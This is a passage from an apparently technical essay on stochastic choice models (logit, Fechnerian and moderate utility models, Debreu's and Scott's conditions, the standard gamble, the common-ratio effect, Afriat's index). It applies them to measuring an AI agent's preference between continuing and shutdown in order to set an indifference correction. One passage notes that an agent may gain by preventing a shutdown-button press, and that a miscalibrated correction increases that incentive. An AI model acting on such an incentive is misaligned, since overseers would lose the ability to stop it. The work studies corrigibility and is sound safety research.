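where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and σ is the noise scale. R. Duncan Luce's 1959 model instead gives each option a positive weight w, and the agent chooses in proportion to the weights:

ρ(x, y) = w(x) / (w(x) + w(y)).

If we write w(x) as exp(v(x)/σ), this becomes

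ρ(x, y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(x) − v(y))/σ)),

which economists call the logit model. It follows from shocks with a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a long right tail. A gap of one noise scale produces a choice frequency of 73% in the logit model and 84% in Thurstone's.

Choice frequencies reveal v only in units of σ, since doubling both leaves every frequency the same. An agent that becomes more careful will therefore appear to have larger utility differences. We can avoid this problem by measuring θ against the gap between two reference outcomes, g (good) and b (bad):

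θ / (v(g) − v(b)) = F⁻¹(ρ(continuing, shutdown)) / F⁻¹(ρ(g, b)).

Here F⁻¹ converts a frequency back into a gap. The noise scale cancels, provided it is the same for both pairs.

Random shocks are not the only route to a Fechnerian model. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study an agent that picks its own choice probabilities and pays a cost c for precision. With two options, it selects the probability p of choosing x that maximises

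p·v(x) + (1 − p)·v(y) − c(p) − c(1 − p).

The best p satisfies v(x) − v(y) = c′(p) − c′(1 − p). The right side rises with p, so p is an increasing function of the utility gap, as in the formula with F. The cost function c(p) = σp ln p gives the logit model.

The same frequencies can thus come from changing preferences or from a stable preference that the agent carries out imperfectly. If the preferences change, θ is only the average of the corrections the agent needs across draws.

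### Debreu's theorem

In a Fechnerian model, comparing two frequencies amounts to comparing two utility gaps. Adding v(b) − v(c) to both sides of v(a) − v(b) ≥ v(c) − v(d) gives v(a) − v(c) ≥ v(b) − v(d). The frequencies must therefore satisfy the quadruple condition, which requires for any four options that

if ρ(a, b) ≥ ρ(c, d), then ρ(a, c) ≥ ρ(b, d).

Ryan (2019), in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*, gives an example of noisy choice that fails this test. Each option has a value between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses an option worth s over one worth a smaller amount t with frequency 0.5 + 0.5s²(s − t). Take options a, b, c and d worth 1, 7/8, 1/2 and 0. The agent chooses a over b and c over d equally often, 56.25% of the time, so a Fechnerian model would make the utility difference between a and b equal to that between c and d. The difference between a and c would then equal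 that between b and d. But the agent chooses a over c 75% of the time and b over d about 83.5% of the time. No Fechnerian model can therefore represent these frequencies, even though the agent always chooses the better option in a pair more often than the worse one.

The economist Gérard Debreu found when the quadruple condition is enough. Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, assumes a rich set of options. If the agent chooses b over a with a frequency of at least q, and c over a with a frequency of at most q, there must be some option d that it chooses over a with frequency exactly q. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, report the result with a further requirement, that ρ(x, z) vary continuously with ρ(x, y) and ρ(y, z). There is then a function v such that

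ρ(a, b) ≥ ρ(c, d) exactly when v(a) − v(b) ≥ v(c) − v(d),

and any other function with this property is a positive multiple of v plus a constant. The utility is cardinal, although nobody has asked the agent about gambles or assumed a formula for F.

We can measure utilities by finding midpoints. We first set v(b) = 0 for a bad option b and v(g) = 1 for a good option g. A rich set contains an option m that loses to g exactly as often as it beats b, so the two utility differences are equal and v(m) = 0.5. In the same way, we can find an option worth 0.25 between b and m, and one worth 0.75 between m and g. We can keep halving until the grid is as fine as we like, then locate shutdown by finding which grid points it beats more than half the time.

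The theorem assumes that pairs of options with equal choice frequencies have equal utility differences. They could instead have equal utility ratios, as Luce's weights illustrate. In a logit model with σ = 1, options with utilities v of 0, 1 and 2 have weights w of 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Both scales describe the same choices equally well, but the middle option lies halfway between the others on the scale of v and only 27% of the way up on the scale of w.

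This bears on an old dispute about whether choices can reveal anything beyond a ranking. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) examine the dispute through the work of the philosopher Patrick Suppes and cautiously defend cardinal utility based on choices, including stochastic ones. An indifference correction must use the utility differences that govern the agent's choices among gambles, and Debreu's theorem doesn't establish that v measures them.

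### Why finitely many options leave a range

Real experiments offer a finite set of options, which may contain no exact midpoints. Dana Scott gave a condition for this case in 1964. It compares two lists of pairs in which each option appears in first place equally often in both lists, and likewise in second place. In a Fechnerian model, the utility gaps in the two lists have the same total, so the frequencies in one list cannot all be at least as high as their counterparts in the other, with at least one strictly higher. When all frequencies lie strictly between 0 and 1, a Fechnerian model fits if and only if no two such lists violate this rule.

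Scott's condition guarantees that a utility function exists, but not that there is only one. Suppose an agent chooses

- the good outcome over the bad one 93% of the time,
- the good outcome over shutdown 85% of the time,
- shutdown over the bad outcome 70% of the time.

If the bad outcome has utility 0 and the good one has utility 1, the order of these frequencies implies only that shutdown is closer to the bad outcome. Its utility can be any number strictly between 0 and 0.5, because for each such number some increasing F fits the three observed frequencies. If continuing is worth 0.5 on this scale, θ can also be anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

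Assuming a formula for F removes most of this uncertainty. From the last two frequencies, the logit model puts shutdown at 0.33 and the normal model puts it at 0.34, so θ is about 0.17 or 0.16, respectively. This precision comes from the assumed shape of the noise, since the data alone are consistent with the whole range.

Adding options narrows the range by adding inequalities, but strict inequalities never reduce it to a point, because a small enough change in the utilities leaves them all true. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) studies how many equalities are enough to do that. Ten ordered options have nine gaps between neighbours, and fixing the ratios among those gaps takes eight independent equations. An experimenter can't verify such equations exactly, because two observed frequencies may match or differ by chance. Fudenberg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about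 the cost function in their model. Finite data fix its shape at only a finite number of points, and uniqueness requires utility differences that can vary freely.

### When some pairs are harder to compare

A Fechnerian model also assumes that equal utility differences produce equal choice frequencies, whichever options are compared. Conditions called stochastic transitivity make this assumption testable. Suppose an agent chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time.

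- Weak transitivity requires that it choose x over z at least half the time.
- Moderate transitivity requires that it choose x over z at least as often as the smaller of the two frequencies.
- Strong transitivity requires that it choose x over z at least as often as the larger of the two.

If x is chosen over y 60% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, then x must be chosen over z at least 50% of the time under weak stochastic transitivity, 60% under moderate and 80% under strong. Fechnerian models satisfy the strong condition because the utility difference between x and z is the sum of the differences between x and y and between y and z, so it is at least as large as either.

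People often violate strong transitivity. In an example by the statistician Leonard Savage, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child is then offered a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child always prefers the second bicycle to the first, but still can't decide between the second bicycle and the pony. Strong transitivity would require the child to always choose the second bicycle over the pony.

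*Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, describes a 1969 experiment in which the true differences were known. Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates chose it 85% of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. A researcher who applied the logit or normal model to each pair would conclude that the first difference in area was about 2.4 times the second, although the two were equal.

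He and Natenzon analyse a model that allows for this, first proposed by Henry Halff in 1976:

ρ(x, y) = F((v(x) − v(y)) / d(x, y)).

The number d(x, y) measures how different x and y are and sets the noise scale for that pair. It must behave like a distance, so the direct route from x to z is never longer than the route through y. He and Natenzon prove that, for a finite set of options, this moderate utility model fits if and only if the agent's choice frequencies satisfy moderate transitivity. Their version of the condition also requires the frequency with which x beats z to be strictly greater than the smaller of the other two, unless all three are equal.

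Each of the main models is a special case of the one below it. Here σ = 1, and the conditions for the top three models assume that no choice frequency is 0 or 1.

| Model | ρ(x, y) | Equivalent condition |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1/(1 + exp(v(y) − v(x))) | Cycles are equally likely in both directions |
| Fechnerian | F(v(x) − v(y)) | Scott's condition |
| Simple scalability | G(v(x), v(y)), rising in v(x) and falling in v(y) | Strong transitivity |
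| Moderate utility | F((v(x) − v(y))/d(x, y)), with d a distance | Moderate transitivity |
| Weak utility | The same, with any positive, symmetric d | Weak transitivity |

Under the logit model's condition, three independent choices are as likely to put x over y, y over z and z over x as to produce the reverse cycle. Random utility models in general need not satisfy any of these conditions. The Condorcet agent, which chooses x over y, y over z and z over x with frequency 2/3 each, violates even weak transitivity.

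Moderate transitivity still constrains behaviour considerably. He and Natenzon calculate that it permits two-thirds of the orderings of pairwise frequencies that weak transitivity allows when there are three options, and fewer than one in 17 when there are five. It also holds in much of the data that violate strong transitivity, including Caltech students' choices among lotteries and female túngara frogs' choices of mates.

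With this added flexibility, choice frequencies alone no longer determine cardinal utility. He and Natenzon's proof uses the ranks 1, 2, 3 and so on as the utilities and chooses the distances to fit the rest of the data. Any moderately transitive frequencies therefore fit a utility function with equal steps between successive ranks. Without an independent way to measure the distances, the frequencies give only a ranking, which isn't enough to determine even the sign of θ.

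Shutdown is especially likely to cause this problem, because it differs from continued operation more than one task differs from another. Suppose a researcher estimates the noise scale from an agent's choices between similar tasks, but the noise scale for choices between continuing and shutting down is three times as large. The researcher will estimate θ at a third of its true value.

### How the result depends on F

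Even when every pair has the same noise scale, we need to know F to convert a choice frequency into a utility gap. The next table compares three noise distributions, using the utility gap that produces a 76% choice frequency as the unit. The Cauchy distribution resembles the normal distribution near its centre but produces extreme shocks far more often.

| Choice frequency | Gap, normal | Gap, logit | Gap, Cauchy |
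|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 76% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 99% | 3.3 | 4.0 | 30 |
| 99.9% | 4.4 | 6.0 | 299 |

For moderate choice frequencies, the normal and logit models imply similar utility differences. At 99.9%, the logit model implies a difference more than a third larger than the normal model does, and Cauchy noise would imply one about 50 times the logit value. A frequency near 100% depends on how often very large shocks occur, and moderate frequencies provide little information about that.

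The obvious test of the noise distribution uses three options. If an agent chooses x over y 76% of the time and y over z 76% of the time, the logit model predicts that it will choose x over z 90.9% of the time, and the normal model predicts 92.1%. With 1,000 trials of each pair, these two predictions differ by only about one standard error, counting sampling error in all three frequencies. A difference of two standard errors would require about 4,500 trials of each pair. Cauchy noise is easier to exclude, since it predicts 86.0%.

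Options further apart distinguish the models better. If x and z are four such steps apart, the normal model predicts that the agent will choose z about twice in 1,000 trials, and the logit model predicts about ten times. But these choices are rare, and the test works only if the noise scale is the same for near and distant pairs.

### When the agent almost always continues

Suppose that an agent chooses continuing over shutdown 99.9% of the time. Even if we know that the logit model is correct, we can't measure the gap well. With n independent choices, the standard error of the estimated gap, in units of σ, is approximately

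1 / √(nρ(1 − ρ)).

With 1,000 choices in a logit model, the standard error of the estimated utility gap is about 0.07 when the choice frequency is 76% (a gap of 1.15) and about 1.0 when it is 99.9% (a gap of 6.9). Estimating the larger gap as precisely as the smaller one would take over 180,000 choices.

The standard error makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because it treats errors in both directions alike. The agent will choose shutdown about once in 1,000 trials on average. If it does so exactly once, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 5.2 to 10.6. There is a 37% chance that it never chooses shutdown, which would make the estimated gap infinite. We could still be 95% confident that the gap is at least 5.8, but we could not put an upper limit on it.

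Choice frequencies can't be used to compare utility differences when an agent always chooses the same option, and more trials won't help. Davidson and Marschak quote a psychologists' rule that equally often noticed differences are equal "unless noticed always or never". Someone who always chooses six cents over five cents and $5,000 over nothing does not value the two differences equally. Their theory therefore assumes that every frequency lies strictly between 0 and 1, and leaves open how to extend it to options that an agent always chooses. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that data can't distinguish a zero probability from a small positive one, so no experiment can confirm the assumption.

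Ryan also considers a weaker Fechnerian model in which F never decreases but may be flat in places. F could reach 100% at some gap and stay there, so that all larger gaps produce identical choices. Occasional slips have a similar effect. If an agent picks at random in 0.2% of trials, it will choose shutdown 0.1% of the time even if the gap is enormous, and the 99.9% frequency of the other option would measure how often the agent slips.

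Repeated questions may not supply independent evidence either, because asking again adds little if the agent remembers its first answer. In a pilot study, Davidson and Marschak found that people almost always made the same choice when they saw the same pair of wagers again, even though the two wagers had the same average payoff. The subjects' remarks suggested that they remembered their earlier answers. In the main experiment, 17 students each made 319 choices without seeing any pair twice, and the researchers matched the wagers in each pair so that neither would be much better than the other.

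### Chains of intermediate options

Davidson and Marschak's matched wagers suggest a way to measure a large utility gap by dividing it into smaller ones. Suppose we can find five options between continuing and shutdown, such as pauses of increasing length, so that the agent chooses each option over the next 76% of the time. In a Fechnerian model, equal frequencies correspond to equal gaps whatever the shape of F, so the total gap is six steps under logit, normal or Cauchy noise. If we instead compared the two endpoints directly and observed a frequency of 99.9%, the gap could be 6.0, 4.4 or 299 steps, respectively.

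Chains also give more precise estimates from the same number of trials. If the true gap is 6.9σ and we have 1,000 logit choices, the standard errors are as follows.

| Equal steps in the chain | Frequency at each step | Standard error of the total gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 96.9% | 0.37 |
| 3 | 90.9% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 76.0% | 0.44 |

Three steps give the smallest error. With more steps, each comparison is more informative, but it gets fewer trials and there are more errors to add up. The six-step estimate still has less than half the uncertainty of the direct comparison, and it depends less on the tails of F.

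This assumes that the noise scale is the same for choices between neighbouring options as for the choice between continuing and shutdown. If the noise grows with the distance between options, a chain of 76% choice frequencies between neighbours can be consistent with very different choice frequencies between continuing and shutdown.

| Noise between options | Predicted frequency, two steps apart | Predicted frequency, six steps apart |
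|---|---|---|
| Constant, normal | 92.1% | 99.999% |
| Constant, logit | 90.9% | 99.9% |
| Normal, with independent noise added at each step | 84.1% | 95.8% |
| Proportional to the number of steps | 76% | 76% |

In the last row, each step from one option to the next adds the same utility difference and the same distance, so the ratio that determines the choice frequency stays the same however many steps separate two options. Because a moderate utility model allows this, six 76% steps imply only that the agent will choose continuing over shutdown at least 76% of the time.

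The experimenter can detect the problem by testing pairs of options two steps apart. With 1,000 trials of each pair, a frequency of 84% or 76% would be clearly distinguishable from the 91% or 92% that constant noise predicts. If the frequency is lower than predicted, neighbouring pairs are easier to compare than distant ones. Adding up the steps, each measured in units of its own noise, then doesn't give the gap between continuing and shutdown in units of the noise in that comparison.

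A chain also needs options with intermediate utilities. An agent might regard a pause of a day and a pause of a year as nearly the same, and permanent shutdown as much worse than either. Adding longer pauses then subdivides the small gaps but not the large one. Debreu's richness assumption fails in that gap, and the estimate of θ again depends on a single pair for which the agent almost always makes the same choice.

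## Whether the scale still works for gambles

An agent can fit a Fechnerian model exactly and still have one utility scale that governs its choice frequencies and another whose expected value ranks gambles. Even a perfect chain of intermediate options measures utility on the first scale, but an indifference correction requires the second.

### One agent with two scales

Suppose a bad outcome, shutdown and a good outcome have utilities 1, 2 and 4. The agent prefers gambles with higher expected utility. When offered two options, it chooses each with probability proportional to its expected utility, as in a model that R. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes considered in 1965. It therefore chooses shutdown over the bad outcome, and the good outcome over shutdown, two-thirds of the time in each case. A researcher who fits a Fechnerian model concludes that the two utility differences are equal and places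 shutdown at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). If continuing is an even gamble between the good and bad outcomes, the researcher also places V at 0.5 and concludes that θ is zero.

In fact, continuing has an expected utility of 2.5, compared with 2 for shutdown, and the agent chooses to continue 56% of the time. On the scale from 0 to 1, shutdown belongs at 0.33, so θ is 0.17. Choices between guaranteed outcomes would not reveal the mistake, because the researcher's scale is the logarithm of the agent's utility and predicts all of those choices exactly.

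Dagsvik (2006), in *Axiomatization of Stochastic Models for Choice under Uncertainty*, shows how much room there is for such errors. The paper combines Debreu's conditions with versions of the continuity and independence axioms that apply to majority choices. The choice frequencies then have the form

ρ(x, y) = F(h(EU(x)) − h(EU(y))),

where EU(x) is the expected utility of x and h can be any continuous increasing function. Frequencies measure h(EU), but θ is a difference in EU. In the example h is the logarithm, and it distorts the spacing of the outcomes much as the square root distorted u.

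### Conditions that join the scales

If h is a straight line, the two scales agree and the agent fits a model called expected utility with Fechnerian noise:

ρ(x, y) = F(EU(x) − EU(y)).

Dagsvik proves that the agent fits this model if we replace the independence axiom for majority choices with a stronger one, called strong independence. Suppose the agent chooses x over y at least as often as it chooses x′ over y′. Strong independence requires this to remain true when we mix all four options with the same option z in the same proportion. Mixing shrinks both differences in expected utility by the same factor, so it can't change which is larger. But mixing can change the order of the frequencies if they depend on anything besides those differences.

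The agent in the example violates strong independence. It chooses shutdown over the bad outcome as often as it chooses the good outcome over shutdown. Mixing each option half-and-half with the good outcome changes the expected utilities from 1, 2 and 4 to 2.5, 3 and 4, and the two frequencies then differ, at 54.5% and 57.1%.

*Stochastic Utility Theorem* (Blavatskyy 2007) derives nearly the same model from a different axiom, common consequence independence. Suppose one gamble gives x with probability a, another gives y with probability a, and both give z otherwise. Under this axiom, replacing z with anything else in both gambles leaves the choice frequency unchanged. Blavatskyy proves that an agent satisfies this axiom, strong stochastic transitivity, continuity and two technical conditions if and only if its choice frequencies never fall as the difference in expected utility rises. Blavatskyy's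 F, unlike Dagsvik's, can have flat stretches.

### Finding out which assumption failed

Common consequence independence tests expected utility and Fechnerian noise together, so we can't tell from a violation which one to give up. Ryan separates these two assumptions by deriving two weaker conditions from the axiom.

- Weak independence: if the agent usually chooses an even mixture of x and z over an even mixture of y and z, then it usually chooses x over an even mixture of x and y, and usually chooses that mixture over y.
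- Stochastic symmetry: the agent chooses x over "x with probability a, otherwise y" exactly as often as it chooses "y with probability a, otherwise x" over y.

Given strong stochastic transitivity and continuity, weak independence guarantees that the agent's majority choices maximise an expected utility. Stochastic symmetry then guarantees that the choice frequencies depend only on differences in expected utility. The two comparisons in stochastic symmetry have the same difference, (1 − a)(EU(x) − EU(y)), so a Fechnerian agent must produce the same frequency in each.

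The agent with utilities 1, 2 and 4 satisfies weak independence because it usually chooses the option with the higher expected utility. It fails the other test because it chooses the good outcome over an even gamble between good and bad 61.5% of the time, but chooses that gamble over the bad outcome 71.4% of the time. With about 180 trials of each pair, these frequencies would be two standard errors apart. Detecting the violation of strong independence with the same confidence would take about 2,900 trials of each pair.

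This result would mean that θ exists but that the formula for converting frequencies into utility differences is wrong. If common consequence independence failed while stochastic symmetry held, expected utility would be at fault, and there might be no θ to measure. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden found clear violations of common consequence independence in a 1998 experiment and blamed expected utility, whereas John Hey has argued that a better model of the noise could explain most such results. Ryan's conditions offer a formal way to settle the dispute, but a failure of symmetry would not show that expected utility holds, because both assumptions could be wrong.

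The diagnosis also depends on background conditions such as continuity. Ryan describes an agent that cares first about the chance of the best prize and looks at the chance of the worst prize only to break ties. Its preferences satisfy weak independence and stochastic symmetry but violate common consequence independence, because they are not continuous.

### Where the noise enters

Economists can make expected utility noisy by adding random shocks to the utilities of outcomes or to the values of whole gambles. Shocks to outcomes give Gul and Pesendorfer's random expected utility, in which every draw is an ordinary expected-utility function. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that with independent shocks to gambles, the agent's momentary preferences violate the independence axiom with probability one.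 The axiom links the value of a mixture to the values of its parts, and independent shocks almost always break that link.

Such an agent will also choose options that are plainly worse. Suppose it must choose between a 51% chance and a 50% chance of the same prize. If the prize is worth ten noise scales and the shocks to the gambles follow the logit model, it takes the 50% chance 47.5% of the time, whereas a random expected utility agent always takes the 51% chance. Similarly, if the agent had a shutdown button, then even with the right θ it would at any moment prefer some chances of shutdown to others, although in no consistent direction.

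Independent shocks also disrupt the link between choice frequencies and attitudes to risk. The economist Nathaniel Wilcox identified the problem for a narrow class of gambles, and Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, showed that it is general. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. The agent's utility for an amount of money m is m^(1−ω)/(1−ω), or the logarithm of m when ω = 1, and a higher ω means the agent is more averse to risk.

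Let the $5 stand for shutdown and the gamble for continuing. If we set the utility of $1 to 0 and that of $60 to 1, continuing has a utility of 0.1 whatever ω is. The frequencies below assume logit noise with σ = 1 in the original units.

| Risk aversion, ω | Chooses the gamble over $5 | Chooses $60 over $1 | Utility of $5, from 0 to 1 | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 100% | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 100% | 0.18 | −0.08 |
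| 0.75 | 22% | 99.9% | 0.28 | −0.18 |
| 2 | 33% | 73% | 0.81 | −0.71 |
| 5 | 44% | 56% | 1.00 | −0.90 |

As risk aversion rises, agents choose the gamble less often up to about ω = 0.75, as expected, but more often beyond that point. The agent with ω = 5 seems close to indifferent, but it needs a correction five times as large as the agent with ω = 0.75 does. This happens because the utility formula shrinks the difference between $60 and $1 from 59 units to 0.25 as ω rises from 0 to 5, while the noise stays the same size. At ω = 5, the model predicts a 44% chance that the agent will choose $1 over $60.

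Measuring θ against the gap between $60 and $1 solves the problem here. Wilcox proposed a similar adjustment, which scales the noise to the range of available outcomes, but Apesteguia and Ballester show that it fails when the gambles involve more than three outcomes. They recommend adding the shocks to ω instead, which gives a form of random expected utility. With logistic shocks of scale 1, an agent whose ω averages 0.75 would choose the gamble 36% of the time, and one whose ω averages 5 would choose it less than 1% of the time.

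The choice of model affects estimates from real data. Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed the choices of 253 experimental subjects and obtained an ω of 0.66 with shocks to gambles and 0.75 with shocks to ω. For the most risk-averse subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

In *Risk Aversion Reversals*, Sung and Wincelberg (2026) prove that this utility formula leads to choices where the more risk-averse of two people takes the safe option less often. This happens whatever form of noise each person has, even if the noise varies continuously from one pair of options to another. In their example, both people have normally distributed noise. Anne has ω = 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.5, and Bob has ω = 0.3 and a variance of 1, so Anne is more risk-averse. Offered $8 or an even gamble between $4 and $12, Anne takes the safe option 60% of the time and Bob 57%. When the amounts are tripled, Anne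 takes it 62% of the time and Bob 65%, although Anne is still more risk-averse. Sung and Wincelberg recommend other utility formulas, such as weighted sums of two functions of the original kind.

According to *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024), the criticism is valid but may ask too much of models of noisy choice. An indifference correction concerns a single agent, so whether a model ranks Anne and Bob correctly matters little here. The more serious problem is that the analyst gets each agent's utilities from an assumed formula. The outcomes of continuing and shutdown are not sums of money, so a designer has little reason to trust any such formula and would do better to measure the utilities of these outcomes directly.

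### The standard gamble

The standard gamble measures utilities without assuming a formula for the utilities or the noise. It applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's best-or-worst gamble to noisy choices. The experimenter adjusts t, the gamble's chance of the good outcome, until the agent chooses the gamble and shutdown equally often. If the agent maximises expected utility with Fechnerian noise, and the good and bad outcomes have utilities 1 and 0, then shutdown's utility S equals t.

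The method doesn't require knowing F, because F(0) is 0.5 for every symmetric noise distribution. It also works if some pairs are noisier than others, since the noise scale changes how quickly choice frequencies move away from 50%, but not where they cross it. In the example with utilities 1, 2 and 4, it correctly places shutdown at 0.33. For a random expected utility agent, t is the median of shutdown's utility across draws, not the mean.

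The standard gamble also fills the gaps that a chain of pauses can leave, because the experimenter can vary t continuously. The choices needed to estimate S have frequencies near 50%, where each choice is most informative. If the good and bad outcomes are ten noise scales apart, 1,000 logit choices near the crossing point give a standard error of about 0.006 for S.

We can find V in the same way by comparing the best-or-worst gamble with the whole prospect of continuing, or we can measure the utility of each outcome of continuing and take the average. The two methods agree if the agent satisfies the independence axiom, but can differ otherwise.

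An example from Ryan (2017), in *Random Binary Choices that Satisfy Stochastic Betweenness*, shows how. The agent's preferences satisfy betweenness but not independence. If b is a gamble's chance of the best of three outcomes and w is its chance of the worst, the agent values the gamble at

(1 − w) / (2 − w − b).

This formula assigns t to a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability t and the worst otherwise, so it is already on the standard-gamble scale. Suppose shutdown leads to the middle outcome, worth 0.5, and continuing is an even gamble between the best and the middle. Averaging the outcome utilities gives V = 0.75 for continuing and a correction of θ = 0.25. But the agent values continuing at only 0.67, which is the value we get by measuring it as a whole, so the correction should be 0.17.

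### The common-ratio effect

People's choices often violate the independence axiom in a way that the standard gamble cannot handle. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 95 people two choices with hypothetical payoffs. In the first, 80% of people chose 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000. In the second, 65% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000.

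Kahneman and Tversky made the second choice from the first by dividing both winning probabilities by four. If winning 4,000 has utility 1 and winning nothing has utility 0, then under expected utility both choices depend on whether the utility of 3,000 is above 0.8, so preferences cannot reverse. But most people acted as if it was above 0.8 when they could have 3,000 for certain, and below 0.8 when they could not. Economists call this pattern the common-ratio effect.

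An agent makes both majority choices if it values 4,000 at 1 and 3,000 at 0.75, and multiplies the expected value of anything uncertain by 0.8. It values the certain 3,000 at 0.75 and the gamble on 4,000 at 0.64, but in the scaled-down choice it values the gamble on 3,000 at 0.15 and the gamble on 4,000 at 0.16. A standard gamble between 3,000 for certain and a chance t of 4,000 gives 3,000 a utility of 0.94, because the agent is indifferent when 0.8t = 0.75. If we divide the probabilities on both sides by four, both options are uncertain, so the factor of 0.8 cancels and the measured utility is 0.75.

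For other agents, the measured utility keeps changing. The last column of the next table uses Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula for how people weigh probabilities, with the parameters they estimated.

| Chance of 3,000 | Utility of 3,000, simple agent | Utility of 3,000, 1992 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.59 |

These shifts can reverse the sign of a correction. Suppose the simple agent values shutdown at 0.75, and continuing gives it a 90% chance of the good outcome. A standard gamble with certain shutdown gives S = 0.94 and θ = −0.04, so a designer would make shutdown slightly less attractive. But when the agent is uncertain whether anyone will press the button, all of its options are uncertain. It then compares 0.9 with 0.75, so the right correction is 0.15. Even without a correction, the agent gains by preventing a press, and the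 designer's correction increases that incentive.

### How much of the effect is noise

Noise alone can produce part of the common-ratio effect. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, which pushes choice frequencies towards 50%. In a logit model, an agent that chooses the certain 3,000 in 80% of trials would choose the 25% chance of 3,000 in about 59%. Blavatskyy's model therefore allows a common-ratio effect even though the agent maximises expected utility. But noise of this kind can't move an individual's choice frequency across 50%.

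Kahneman and Tversky's figures come from a group, which makes them harder to interpret. Suppose that everyone maximises expected utility, that each person's noise is the same in both choices, and that small shocks are more likely than large ones. If 80% choose the certain 3,000, at least 50% should then choose the 25% chance of 3,000, but only 35% did. If the noise can differ between the choices, the minimum falls to 30%. For example, 60% of people might almost always take the certain 3,000 and split evenly in the scaled-down choice. The other 40% might split evenly in the original choice and almost always take the chance of 4,000 in the scaled-down one.

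McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to remove the influence of noise by asking people to value gambles instead of choosing between them. They found no systematic preference that would produce the common-ratio effect among 900 participants. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that such valuations can be misleading when choices are noisy, and that a very wide range of average valuations is compatible with expected utility. They prefer to test whether the majority choice changes when the probabilities are scaled down. By that test, 41% of 143 earlier studies show a common-ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In the data from McGranaghan and colleagues, both figures are 10%.

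Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute much of this difference to the payoffs and probabilities that researchers chose, because earlier studies concentrated on a narrow range in which the effect is common. An average across studies is therefore a poor guide to how far one agent's measured utilities will shift. A designer would have to repeat the standard gamble with scaled-down probabilities, ideally ones close to the chances of shutdown that the agent will face. Dividing the probabilities by four makes the standard error of S four times as large, so matching the original precision would take 16 times as many choices.

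## Nearly consistent preferences and the error of the nearest utility function

When an agent violates the independence axiom or Scott's condition only slightly, a designer fitting a utility function to it wants the errors in θ to be small too. Most measures of inconsistency are indices, which score a set of choices without limiting how wrong the fitted utilities can be. A distance bound does set a limit. It is a theorem that if an agent's inconsistency is at most ε, some perfectly consistent agent resembles it to within an amount that depends on ε. For an indifference correction, the type of resemblance matters, because the two agents could buy nearly the same goods and still need very different corrections.

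### Afriat's efficiency index

Economists most often measure inconsistency with an index that Sydney Afriat introduced in the early 1970s. It applies to a consumer who buys bundles of goods at various prices. If the consumer buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost less, we infer that the consumer prefers x to y. The purchases are inconsistent if these inferences form a cycle. We can remove the cycles by drawing the inference only when y would have cost less than some fraction of the price of x. Afriat's index is the largest fraction that leaves no cycles, so a perfectly consistent consumer scores 1.

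Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, explain that a score of 0.95 on Afriat's index guarantees that, for some utility function, no bundle more than about 5% cheaper than the consumer's choice is better than that choice. The index therefore limits how much money the consumer could have saved, but it does not limit the error in any utility, which remains ordinal even at a score of 1.

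A higher score on the critical cost efficiency index doesn't necessarily mean more stable preferences. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, imagines two consumers, Alice and Bob, who share the same pair of utility functions. Under one function they spend 90% of their budget on the first of two goods, and under the other they spend 90% on the second. Alice acts on one function in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates between the two. Both score 0.8, because the index depends on the worst conflict between purchases and not on how often conflicts occur. In another of Echenique's examples, the consumer whose two utility functions differ more gets the higher score.

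A nearest utility function may not exist. Suppose a consumer buys x on Monday, when y costs a penny more than the budget, and buys y on Tuesday, when x is cheaper. A utility function that ranks y above x fits both purchases. If y cost a penny less on Monday, the consumer could have bought it then, and no continuous, increasing utility function would fit both purchases. But for any efficiency below 1, some such function would fit them at that efficiency, so Afriat's index would still be 1.

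Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, prove that this problem is general, because no continuous index gives a perfect score to exactly those data sets that fit a continuous, increasing utility function. They also find that there is usually no best-fitting function under a standard measure of misfit. One can still compare some bundles by working out which preferences the data robustly support.

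### Bounds on demand and on trade-offs

A demand function gives the quantities a consumer buys at every combination of prices and income. Its Slutsky matrix records how the demand for each good responds to each price when income changes just enough to keep the old bundle affordable. Utility maximisation imposes three conditions on the matrix:

- Symmetry: the price of tea affects purchases of coffee exactly as much as the price of coffee affects purchases of tea.
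- Negative semidefiniteness: on balance, a price change never shifts purchases towards the goods that have become relatively dearer.
- Singularity: raising all prices and income in the same proportion changes nothing.

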